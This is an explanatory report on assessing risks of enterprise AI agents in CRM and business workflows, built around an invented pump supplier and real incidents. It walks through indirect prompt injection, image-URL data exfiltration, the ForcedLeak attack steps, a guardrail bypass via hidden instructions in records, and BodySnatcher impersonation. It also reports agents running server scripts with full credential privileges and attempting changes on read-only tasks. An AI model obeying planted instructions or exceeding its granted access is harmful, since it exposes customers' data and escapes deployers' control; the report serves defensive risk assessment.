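# Enterprise AI agents in CRM, browser automation and business workflows: how to assess the risks of a deployment

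## What enterprise agents are and how they differ from consumer chat

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, repeatedly reading information, choosing an action and seeing the result. An enterprise agent is one that a company deploys inside its own business systems, with access to company data and the power to act on it. Sales departments use such agents to sort enquiries and write first replies, and support departments use them to answer tickets or issue refunds. Other agents operate websites or start payments that a person later approves.

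Two kinds of company are involved in a working agent. The provider makes the model or the software platform that delivers it, and the deployer uses the agent in its business. The deployer usually knows little about how the provider trained the model, but it decides which messages the agent reads, which records it can open and which actions it can take, and much of the risk comes from those decisions.

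Most people know language models from chat, where a person types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A company's agent may use the same model, but the setup around it is different.

### One enquiry, step by step

Tarnbeck Pumps, an invented company, sells industrial pumps. An agent handles the roughly 600 messages the company receives each day, which are leads from its website's quote form and support emails. For each message, the agent looks up the sender's company on the web, updates the customer database and sends a reply. It may offer a discount of up to 10%.

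A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot search the web or open a database by itself. It can write a request in a set format, such as a request to find the customer with a given email address. Ordinary software can then carry out the request and add the result to the model's next input. A tool is a function that the agent can call in this way. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its calls. For example, if a dairy asks for a price on four replacement pumps, the agent might call a customer search tool, which finds two earlier orders, and then call tools to search the web, update a database and finally send an email.

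Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, writes this loop down formally, and the notation is useful because it marks the place where a company can step in. At step $t$ the agent takes an observation $o_t$ from its environment (for Tarnbeck, the mailbox, the database and the web) and retrieves whatever it has stored that seems relevant, $m_t$. The model, written $\pi_\theta$, then proposes an action:

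$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

A set of verifiers $\mathcal{V}$ checks the proposal and yields the action that the harness will really carry out:

$$\hat{a}_t = \text{Validate}(\mathcal{V}, \tilde{a}_t)$$

Running that action changes the environment and the memory, and the next turn begins. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples its action from a probability distribution, so the same dairy could send the same message twice and get two different replies. The deployer can intervene between the proposed action $\tilde{a}_t$ and the executed action $\hat{a}_t$. For example, the harness can reject any discount above 10%. If the deployer leaves $\mathcal{V}$ nearly empty, the harness runs whatever the model proposes.

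According to Xu, how carefully an action should be checked depends on its impact and on whether anyone can undo it. Tarnbeck's customer search changes nothing. A wrong phone number in the database does some harm until somebody corrects it. The company cannot recall an emailed discount, and the customer may well expect Tarnbeck to honour it.

### The database, the browser and the workflow

Tarnbeck's database is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which a company uses to keep records of its customers, leads, deals and support cases. A lead is a possible customer, and its record often begins with a web form that anyone can fill in. If a salesperson thinks the lead is real, the person becomes a contact under a company account, and the possible sale becomes a deal with an amount and a stage. Support cases are linked to the same account. A customer's page can therefore include both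 a credit limit entered by the finance department and a paragraph written by a stranger, and the agent reads both as text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in such a paragraph, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

A tool normally reaches the CRM through a programming interface, a set of commands that one program offers to others. Many systems have no such interface, or none that covers the job, so a company may use a browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types in them, usually while logged in as a user. Some browser agents read the page's code. Others work from screenshots, since newer models can take in images as well as text. Xu describes designs in which separate tools first recognise the words and layout on the screen, and the model then decides where to click. If Tarnbeck wanted its agent to file warranty claims on a manufacturer's old web portal,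 the agent would have to click and type in the portal more or less as an employee does.

Most of these actions are part of a workflow, a sequence of steps that involves several people and systems. For example, a quotation leads to an order, which leads to a delivery and an invoice. The workflow state is the set of facts established by earlier steps, such as approvals given or data included, that determine whether the next action is allowed. An approval gate is a point where an action waits until a person or a fixed rule allows it. At Tarnbeck, an 8% discount goes through immediately, but a 15% discount waits for the sales manager.

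*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that organisations hand individual steps of a workflow to agents without studying how a mistake at one step affects later ones. Its example is loan approval at a bank. A wrong field in a lead record can look harmless but become a problem when the credit check relies on it.

### What older automation did differently

Companies automated office work long before language models. Email filters sort mail by sender. Robotic process automation, which became popular in the 2010s, replays a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes across several programs. A similar rule at Tarnbeck might send every lead whose country field is "Germany" to the Hamburg office.

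The rule does not interpret anything, so a customer who picks "Germany" and then writes in the comment box that the plant is moving to Austria next month is still routed to Hamburg. An agent can take the comment into account. This is what makes agents attractive, because much sales and support work consists of free text that no fixed rule could handle.

The price is predictability. Huo and colleagues put the contrast in terms of determinism: traditional software gives the same output for the same input, and an agent may not. One consequence is that a test can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday though nobody has changed the system. Another concerns the way things break. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent that misunderstands a request at its first step can work on through dozens of further steps and hand over a finished, wrong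 result. (It should be said that old automation can fail silently too. A script that types into the wrong box after a screen redesign will go on doing so, but it does so every time, and a programmer can reproduce the fault.)

The agent also has a less obvious drawback, because if it can interpret "we are moving to Austria", it can also interpret other sentences in the comment box, including some that Tarnbeck would want it to ignore. The old rule files the lead under Hamburg whatever the customer writes there. Real systems often combine agents with fixed rules, and the 10% cap on Tarnbeck's discounts is a sensible place for a fixed rule.

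### How many companies run them

Good figures on enterprise agents are scarce. Statistical offices sample carefully but mostly ask about AI in general, and the surveys that cover agents tend to reach managers who are already interested in the subject.

The best-known survey of the second sort, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and defined agents as systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. These figures are probably higher than the share for business as a whole, because nearly nine in ten of the respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly. The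 U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

Part of that gap comes from who is surveyed and how the question is worded. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, counted 35% of businesses with ten or more staff as AI users in June 2026, but it also cites a survey of senior executives that put the British figure at 71%. The ONS explains that executives report whether the firm uses any AI technology anywhere, while lower estimates capture direct use by workers or particular functions. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

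The clearest official figure for agents in particular is old. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 firms conducted for the UK's science and technology department between February and May 2025, found that 16% used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all the firms. Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), appeared in October 2026 and is worth checking before quoting the 7%. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is more recent than the 2025 survey but groups agents with plain chatbots. It found that 19.2% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services, and 28.2% of those had "virtual agents or chat bots", or around 5% of all businesses. In wholesale trade, which would probably include a pump supplier, only 7.9% used AI of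 any kind.

In mid-2026, about two in five large companies were probably extending agents beyond a pilot in at least one part of the business. The share among businesses of all sizes was probably much lower, quite possibly in single digits.

Agents have spread further in IT than in sales or support. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the McKinsey results by function, reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any function, and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest, with marketing and sales in between. There are reasons to expect growth in sales and support, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on the winter of 2025–26, reports that 52% of American firms using AI use it in sales and marketing, more than in any other function. The 199 customer service leaders whom Gartner (2026)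 surveyed in April and May reported a 38% rise in AI spending while their overall budgets grew by 2%, with some of the money for AI coming from labour budgets.

Two other figures in circulation do not measure adoption. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 42% of 501 American business leaders were testing a few agents, 43% were expanding them and 15% had scaled them. Those shares add up to 100%, so they cover only companies that were at least testing agents. According to OpenAI, as cited in TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'*, agents produce 55% of the output tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates) among its business customers in the EU. Agents generate a lot of text, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of that share.

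### Property by property

Consumer chat is the natural comparison, but it is no longer the only thing that consumers use. Some people now give an assistant access to their email, calendar and shopping accounts, and that arrangement belongs between the other two:

| Property | Consumer chat | Consumer assistant with email and shopping access | Tarnbeck's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs it | The person typing | Its owner | The company, through standing instructions written in advance |
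| Who wrote what it reads | Mostly the same person | The owner, plus anyone who emails the owner or runs a web shop | Mostly outsiders: leads, support emails, web pages |
| Whose data it can reach | What the user pastes in | The owner's, and whatever correspondents have sent | All of Tarnbeck's customers' |
| What it can change | Nothing outside the conversation | The owner's mailbox, calendar and orders | CRM records, prices offered, emails in the company's name |
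| Whether anyone reads each output | Yes, the person who asked | Sometimes, often only before a purchase | Nobody, unless the company arranges it |
| How many cases it handles | A few a day | Perhaps dozens a day | 600 a day |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the user | Mostly the owner | Customers as well as the company |

In plain chat, one person asks the question, supplies most of the text, reads the answer and suffers if it is wrong. Chat can still cause harm, because people often believe wrong answers, but a mistake has no effect outside the conversation until that person acts on it.

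At Tarnbeck the roles come apart. A sales director wrote the instructions some months ago. The text comes from the dairy, or from someone who says he is the dairy. The agent then acts with delegated authority, meaning permissions that the company has lent it and that the dairy does not have. If it attaches the wrong customer's order history to its reply, the person who suffers is a third party who never dealt with the agent and may not know that Tarnbeck has one. (Who must answer for it in law is a separate matter.)

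The risk in some rows depends on others. Access to every customer's records would be a minor concern if the agent read only messages from Tarnbeck's own staff, or if it could not send email. Because the agent can read outsiders' messages, access these records and send email, a message from an outsider could lead it to disclose customer data.

### What volume does to a small error rate

Suppose Tarnbeck's agent handles 600 items a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong (all figures here are illustrative). It makes 3 errors a day, or about 1,100 a year if the mailbox is open every day (3 × 365 = 1,095). If somebody reads every reply before it goes out and catches 90% of the errors, about 110 a year still get through.

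An error rate of 0.5% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because the agent takes roughly five steps for each message: read it, look up the company, update the CRM, settle the discount and write the reply. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time, and failures at different steps are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is $1 - 0.999^5$, or almost exactly 0.5%.

Reviewing 600 messages at one minute each takes ten hours, which is more than one employee's working day and a fair part of what the company hoped to save. The company may be tempted to check only a sample. A reviewer who reads one reply in ten and catches 90% of the errors in that sample stops 9% of all errors, leaving about 1,000 a year. By comparison, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day, at the same error rate, gets about 18 wrong answers a year, and she sees each of them.

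Most of Tarnbeck's 1,100 errors would be trivial, such as a misfiled lead or a clumsy salutation, but the average doesn't distinguish these from the serious ones. It also doesn't show whether errors are clustered. If the standing instructions contain last year's price for one pump, every quotation for that pump is wrong from the first morning, and the agent makes a year's worth of errors in a week. An average over ordinary mail also doesn't measure how the agent responds to a message written to make it fail.

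Companies don't often leave the output of AI in general unread. In the DSIT survey, 84% of firms that used AI applied at least some human checking to its output, 67% applied significant checking and 2% applied none. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* similarly reports that 66% of American firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks. Both sources mostly describe writing aids and search, used by a worker at the keyboard.

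The evidence on agents is thinner. The IT services firm Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian trade-press report on the survey, puts the share of organisations that let agents decide across several business functions without human approval at 10%. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives a much higher figure. Among organisations that already run autonomous agents, 56% either let some changes to live software go through on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% the month before. The fall may reflect who answered as much as any change in opinion, and changing software is different from replying to customers. Still, these companies had at least considered removing human review from work where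 mistakes are expensive.

### How much of the difference is real

There is a reasonable argument that the line between enterprise and consumer use is in the wrong place. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project that builds simulated systems for security tests, groups personal email and calendar agents with agents for CRM and finance. Its simulated systems include Gmail and PayPal alongside Salesforce, a widely used CRM. This grouping fits how the agents work, because a personal assistant that reads an inbox reads text from strangers, and one with a payment account can spend money while its owner is asleep. An emptied account may harm that owner more than a year of misquoted pumps would harm Tarnbeck.

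Volume also separates the two less cleanly than the table suggests. Six hundred cases a day is a lot for one deployer, but a popular consumer assistant handles far more across all its users, and a flaw in it reaches all of them. Tarnbeck differs in that a single company's instructions and permissions govern all 600 cases, so one bad setting affects every case.

Companies also have protections that a household lacks. An administrator can restrict which records an account may open. The systems keep logs, so someone can reconstruct what the agent did, and larger firms employ security staff to review them. A company can test an agent on old messages for a month before letting it answer new ones. A consumer mostly gets the provider's built-in safeguards and perhaps a prompt to confirm a purchase. On this argument, a well-run enterprise deployment could easily be safer than consumer use.

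A company's protections help only if the company uses them, and the survey evidence on this is discouraging, though weak. News Anyway cites a Deloitte study of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, in which 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) describes a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, of whom 10% said they could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent within one to two hours. Dataiku, which commissioned that survey, sells AI software to companies and stands to gain if they worry about this. Both surveys report managers' opinions of their own firms rather than test results, and nobody has asked households the same questions. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a protection is working just because a company has it.

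Enterprise agents and consumer chat therefore differ in degree, and a deployer can choose where to sit on most rows of the table. A consumer who lets an assistant pay bills unattended is somewhat closer to Tarnbeck's position. Tarnbeck could move closer to consumer chat by having the agent draft replies for a salesperson to send. On the figures above, that would stop about 1,000 errors a year and take ten hours of reading a day.

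## Recording what the agent connects to and whose authority it uses

Tarnbeck needs an inventory of what its agent connects to before it can decide how closely to check the agent. The inventory should cover the triggers that start a run, the data sources the agent reads, the tools it can call and the downstream systems that act on what it writes. It should also list the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the agent's software uses to access other systems. Credentials can take the longest to list, because the people who built the agent may have reused an existing account without checking what else that account can do.

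Tarnbeck's inventory might look like this (the details are invented):

| Connection | What the agent uses it for | Credential | What the credential permits | What depends on it downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote form on the website | Each new lead starts a run | None, since anyone can submit the form | Creating a lead | Sales forecasts count the leads |
| Support mailbox | New mail starts a run, and the agent sends replies | Mailbox token | Reading and deleting eight years of mail, sending to any address | Customers rely on the prices and dates in replies |
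| Web search | Looking up the sender's company | Key from a search company | Any query | The search company sees the queries |
| CRM | Finding customers, updating leads and cases, recording discounts | Account made in 2021 for a newsletter program | Reading, editing and exporting every record, including credit limits | The order system copies delivery addresses every night |
| Notes file | Keeping tips for later runs | The harness's own access | Reading and rewriting the file | Every later run reads it |

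The CRM row is the worrying one because the agent looks up one customer at a time, but its account could export them all. The standing instructions may prohibit changes to credit limits, but the CRM would still accept a change if the agent made one.

The last column is easy to leave out because it lists systems the agent never contacts. Tarnbeck's agent has no connection to the order system, but if the agent overwrites the dairy's delivery address in the CRM, the order system copies the mistake overnight and the next four pumps go to the wrong town.

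### Ways of connecting an agent

Some CRM platforms come with agents built in. In Salesforce's Agentforce, an administrator divides the work among subagents, each with its own instructions and a list of actions it may take, such as looking up an order or running a short program inside the CRM. When a message comes in, the model picks the subagent that fits and then chooses among that subagent's actions. Tarnbeck could have a quotation subagent with actions for finding a customer and drafting a quotation, and none for deleting records. The platform's ordinary permission settings apply to such an agent, but a developer can write an action that runs with wider access than the account behind it. Whoever compiles the inventory therefore has to check the access each action runs with, as well as the account's permissions.

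A company can also connect an agent from outside, through programming interfaces. The company's developers write a tool for each operation they want to allow, or they install a ready-made set. Many ready-made sets use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for presenting tools to a model that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The program that provides the tools, called an MCP server, often holds the credential for the system they connect to, so installing one adds another piece of third-party software to the list.

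An agent with a command line writes commands and short programs, which the harness runs. The agent can send the platform any request its credential allows, including requests nobody anticipated. The last route is the browser, where the text on web pages creates additional risks.

### What the terminal-agent study found

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared three of these routes on 729 tasks. All eight authors work at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT and support departments, and 330 of the tasks took place on its platform. The rest used GitLab, where programmers manage code, and ERPNext, a system for orders, stock and accounts. Typical tasks were ordering a laptop from a catalogue or creating a sales invoice. One agent had a browser, another had ready-made MCP tools, and the third had only a terminal (a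 command line) and a place to keep files. Each agent was tested with the same four models, and a separate program checked whether the requested result was there.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the browser agent completed 79.9% of the tasks at an average model cost of $3.97 per task. The terminal agent completed 78.7% at $1.22, and the agent with MCP tools completed 39.2% at $0.58. With two of the other models, the browser and terminal agents were within a point of each other, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the terminal agent completed 77.5% and the browser agent 68.9%. The terminal agent cost less than the browser agent with all four models.

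The MCP agent did badly mostly because it lacked the tools it needed. The set of 83 tools had none for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. On the 444 tasks that every route could in principle manage, the MCP agent still scored only 60.0% under Opus 4.6, against 78.8% for the terminal, partly because a tool for creating a record might accept only a few of the record's dozens of fields. An agent given a single general tool that could send any request to the platform's programming interface scored 79.2% at $0.25 a task. Most of the terminal's advantage over the MCP tools therefore came from being able to send any request.

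A deployer may not want to grant that freedom. Tarnbeck's agent repeats the same five steps all day, so a few tools written for those steps would probably lose little. The MCP sets in the study, by contrast, were general-purpose, and nobody had adapted them to the tasks. None of the routes was reliable enough to run unsupervised. Each type of ServiceNow task had ten variants, and the terminal agent with Opus 4.6 got all ten right for only 40.6% of the types.

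A short list of tools can also restrict an agent less than it appears to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it used one of its tools to create a script on the server and ran it with all the privileges of its credential. Bechard and colleagues conclude that controls should apply to the credential. In the ServiceNow runs they analysed, 97.3% of the terminal agent's tool calls used one standard command for sending web requests. They argue that blocking that command would achieve little because the agent could write a short script to send the same requests.

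They would put the limits at the boundary of the agent's environment instead. The agent would run in an isolated container that can connect only to the platform. Its account would have only the permissions its role requires, with read-only access if the job is just looking things up. A small program between the agent and the platform would hold the credential and add it to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees it. That program could also log requests and refuse any that are not on an approved list.

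The design is sensible, but the study did not test it. The researchers ran no attacks, and their harness left the credential where the agent could read it. They also acknowledge that well-defined tools are easier to audit than free-form commands. Account permissions also cannot separate a correct action from a wrong one of the same kind. Tarnbeck's agent must be able to email customers, so its permissions also allow it to send the dairy's prices to the dairy's competitor.

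Mistakes of this sort were uncommon in the study. The terminal agent tried to change something in 9 of the 465 runs where the task was only to find information, and the MCP agent did so in 2 of 466. In one GitLab task, three of the four models tried to replace a news feed's token when they only had to read it. The researchers could not count these attempts for the browser agent, because in its record a click that submits a form looks the same as a click that opens a menu.

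The study is also relevant to the last row of Tarnbeck's table. Letting the terminal agent keep notes from one task to the next cut its cost per ServiceNow task by 43.7%, so companies have a good reason to allow it. But the agent writes these notes itself after reading whatever it encounters during a task, and Bechard and colleagues advise treating them as untrusted input.

### Three identities

If the credential limits what the agent can do, it matters whose credential it is. An agent can use the identity of the person who gave it the task, a service account (an account made for programs) shared with other software, or an identity of its own.

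| | Requesting user's identity | Shared service account | The agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Whatever that user can reach | Whatever any program on the account has ever needed | Whatever an administrator has granted this agent |
| What the log shows | The user's name, often with nothing to mark the agent's actions | The account's name, for several programs at once | The agent's name, and the person behind the request only if the harness records it |
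| How to revoke access | Cancel the agent's session or token, if the platform lists it separately; otherwise lock out the user too | Change the secret, which stops every program that uses it | Disable one account |

Letting an agent use the user's identity is attractive because the agent can do only what the user can, but an administrator can do a great deal. ServiceNow lets administrators act as another user, for example to see what that user sees, and the terminal-agent study included ten tasks that involved this. The terminal agents failed all ten because the switch depends on data stored in the browser. The browser agents could switch in two clicks and succeeded in 95% of runs. An agent in an administrator's browser can therefore end up acting under another user's name.

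This option is also unavailable for most of Tarnbeck's work. The dairy has no account in Tarnbeck's CRM, so the agent has no user identity to act under when the dairy's email comes in. The agent currently shares the newsletter program's account, so if a customer record changes, the log cannot show which program changed it. A separate identity would suit the agent better. Similarly, Agentforce agents that serve customers run under a dedicated user, while those that help employees can run as the logged-in employee.

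Giving an agent its own identity shows that the agent acted, but not on whose behalf. If a salesperson who may see only northern customer accounts asks the agent about a southern one, the agent can answer if its own access covers the whole country, because the CRM identifies only the agent.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records gave their file name when asking the compiler to save some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite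 them.

The compiler had two kinds of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to keep track of which one it was using. Tarnbeck's agent has the same problem. Suppose a stranger writes in, claiming to be the dairy's new buyer, and asks for a copy of last year's orders. The agent searches the CRM under its own account, the CRM confirms that this account may read the orders, and the agent sends them. Every permission check worked as designed, but none tested whether the stranger was allowed to see the orders.

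A language model is an easier deputy to manipulate than a compiler, since it can respond to any plausible story in an email. The remedy is still largely to pass the requester's authority along with the request. Tarnbeck's harness could confine each search to the customer account on which the sender's address is registered, so a stranger writing from an unknown address would get nothing. This protection is limited because an email address is weak evidence of who is writing.

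### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow made that mistake in a product for AI agents. AppOmni, which sells security software for business platforms, reported the flaw in October 2025 and published its account, under the name BodySnatcher, in January 2026. Employees can reach ServiceNow's chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. The platform first checks a secret key to confirm that the request comes from an approved program. It then matches the user to a ServiceNow account so that the chatbot can act with that user's permissions.

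Both steps were weak in the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. For the first step, ServiceNow had shipped the same key to every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it anywhere those connections were active. The second step required only an email address, not a password or a code from a phone. An outsider with the key and an administrator's email address could talk to the chatbot as that administrator.

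According to AppOmni, this was a fairly minor problem on its own, because the older chatbot could only follow scripts that developers had written, and its replies went to an address the attacker did not control. The agents made it serious because an internal function could start any active agent, even one the company had never put into a chat channel. One of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied could create records in any table, and Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher, used it to create a new user with administrator rights. The agent stopped each time to ask for confirmation. Costello could not see the question, but he could send an approval under the same false identity, and the agent carried on.

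ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of the report by replacing the keys and removing the example agent. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), lists two affected products, the software for AI agents and the chatbot's programming interface. According to the entry's description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) reproduces, someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known case of anyone exploiting it.

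AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company sells a product that guards against such attacks, so its claim deserves some caution. An intruder could get in through an ordinary login mistake, of a kind decades older than language models, and the agent determined how much damage the intruder could then do.

The case also complicates the table of identities, because the agent ran with the requesting user's permissions, which should limit it best, but the platform had misidentified the user. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a platform links an outside person to an account. It also recommends switching off unused agents, and ServiceNow can list those idle for more than 90 days. An inventory of only the agents a company chose to deploy would have missed the one Costello used.

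### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The thefts of August 2025 involved Drift, a chat agent for company websites sold by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce records through OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another without a password. The connecting program receives a token, and in this case anyone with a copy of the token could use it, so the thieves didn't have to deceive an agent or even talk to one.

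Salesloft said in a statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, at some point between March and June 2025. It said they then entered Drift's systems at Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the two systems or why the tokens were there.

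*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the exports of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves sent their queries straight to Salesforce, so a better or more cautious model in the chat window would not have stopped them. They then searched the results for passwords and keys to other systems. The investigators found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

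One of the victims, the internet services company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. It used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. On 12 August an intruder logged in to its Salesforce system with the Drift integration's credential, and over the next two days counted the records and studied how the support team worked. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, and replaced them all.

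A contact form with a chatbot does not obviously need to read old support cases, but the credential allowed it to, much as Tarnbeck's newsletter account allows its agent to export every customer. The thefts also suggest adding a column to the inventory for where each credential is stored and who looks after it. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that the tokens were on Salesloft's side of the connection. Customers thought of Drift as an approved Salesforce app, but the safety of their CRM data depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud.

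Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token on 20 August, but victims took longer to find out what had happened. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without telling them that tokens had been stolen, and Cloudflare learned only on 23 August that it was among the victims. Drift had its own user account at Cloudflare, so Cloudflare could disable that account and its secrets without locking out any employee. Larsen and colleagues also told victims to search their logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection user. A separate identity made the clean-up easier, but it did not prevent the theft, because the permissions were broad and another company held the token.

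Cloudflare disconnected Drift and every other outside program from its Salesforce system, then reconnected each one with new secrets and stricter controls. A company without an inventory of these programs would have had to compile one that week.

### Permission mistakes that were there before

The Drift thefts required stolen tokens, but in the 2026 thefts from Salesforce Experience Cloud sites, the data was already open to the public. Companies use Experience Cloud to build public websites and customer portals on top of CRM records. Visitors who have not logged in share a guest profile, and the company's administrator decides which records that profile can read. Where administrators had allowed too much access, thieves could collect customer records without logging in.

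The thieves did not need an agent to do this. If a company puts an agent on such a portal and lets it answer visitors with the guest profile's permissions, the agent can reach the same records, and the platform would treat its searches as legitimate. The agent might also make the mistake easier to find, because a visitor could ask for the records in ordinary English, whereas the thieves had to know how to query the site directly.

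The permissions on Tarnbeck's newsletter account are an error of the same kind. Since 2021 the account has been able to read and export every customer record. This did no harm for five years because the newsletter program retrieved only names and email addresses.

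## Tracing text from outsiders through leads, tickets and messages

Once Tarnbeck knows what its agent connects to, it can trace untrusted text through those connections. Text is untrusted if the person who wrote it has no authority to instruct the agent. At Tarnbeck, that includes comments entered on the quote form, every support email and every web page the agent opens when it looks up a sender.

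The agent can't ignore such text, because its job is to read it. Salesforce's *Introducing Agentforce Sales in Slack* advertises agents that prioritize leads, and shows one notifying a seller in a team channel about new leads from the website. Anyone who can fill in the website's form can therefore give that agent text to read.

### Why a model cannot keep data and instructions apart

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When the dairy's enquiry arrives, the harness joins Tarnbeck's standing instructions, the enquiry and the results of any tool calls, and passes them to the model together. Markers show where each part begins, and providers train their models to give the company's part more weight, but an unusual message can overcome this tendency. Nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the enquiry from changing what the model does next, and the agent could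 not respond to what the dairy wrote if the enquiry had no such effect.

Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection. Programmers built database commands by pasting in whatever a user had typed, so an attacker could type text that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separate channel, although a deployer can put limits around the model.

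Even a reliable separation would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the dairy asks for a price on four pumps by Thursday, with a copy to a colleague at another address. The dairy is an outsider, but Tarnbeck wants the agent to act on these requests. A request for another customer's prices could be worded just as politely. To tell the two apart, the agent has to know what the dairy is entitled to ask for, which it can't determine from the wording of the email.

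Salesforce's Agentforce has a guardrail meant to make the model treat the results of tool calls as data rather than instructions, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce. Researchers at Zenity, which sells security products for agents, got past it by hiding instructions in Salesforce records. How often such attacks succeed depends on the model and the setup, so deployers have to test their own.

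### The three conditions for theft

In June 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described what he called the "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, it can send information out, and it reads untrusted text, through which the attacker can reach it. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails.

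The third condition, an outbound channel, is the hardest to check. This is any route by which information can leave the company through the agent, and some routes do not look like sending data. For example, when a browser displays an image from the web, it requests the image from an address, and the server's owner sees the full address. If the agent's answer includes an image whose address contains a customer's name, displaying the answer is enough to send the name to that owner. Zenity traces this technique to Johann Rehberger's June 2023 demonstration against a Bing agent.

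Tarnbeck's agent meets all three conditions, as its inventory shows.

The conditions describe theft, but an agent can do other damage without meeting all of them. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration against Einstein, Salesforce's earlier family of AI features. Michael Bargury of Zenity planted harmless-looking support cases and waited for a salesperson to ask a routine question. The planted text then made Einstein reroute customer contacts through domains an attacker would control. The attack needed untrusted text and permission to edit records, but the agent did not have to send anything out. A trace therefore has to cover what the agent can change as well as what it can reveal.

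### ForcedLeak

Noma Security, another seller of protection for AI agents, reported a flaw in Agentforce to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and made it public on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker fills in a Web-to-Lead form, Salesforce's standard form for collecting enquiries from a public website. The description field accepts about 42,000 characters, as ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes, which leaves plenty of room to bury instructions in a plausible enquiry.
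2. Salesforce stores the text as part of an ordinary lead record, where it can sit unnoticed.
3. An employee asks Agentforce about the lead. The request is a normal one, and the employee has no reason to suspect the record.
4. The agent reads the record, follows the planted instructions and collects the email addresses of other leads.
5. The agent ends its answer with an image whose web address contains those email addresses. The employee's browser requests the image, and the addresses go to whoever owns the domain.

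The attacker never logs in to Salesforce or talks to the agent. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called it a classic case of the trifecta.

Before building the ForcedLeak attack, the researchers tested whether the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales. They asked it what colour red and yellow make, and it answered correctly (Dataconomy, 2025). An agent that declined such questions would be a little harder to steer, but this would be a weak defence because the harmful step in ForcedLeak was a question about leads' email addresses, which is well within a sales agent's subject.

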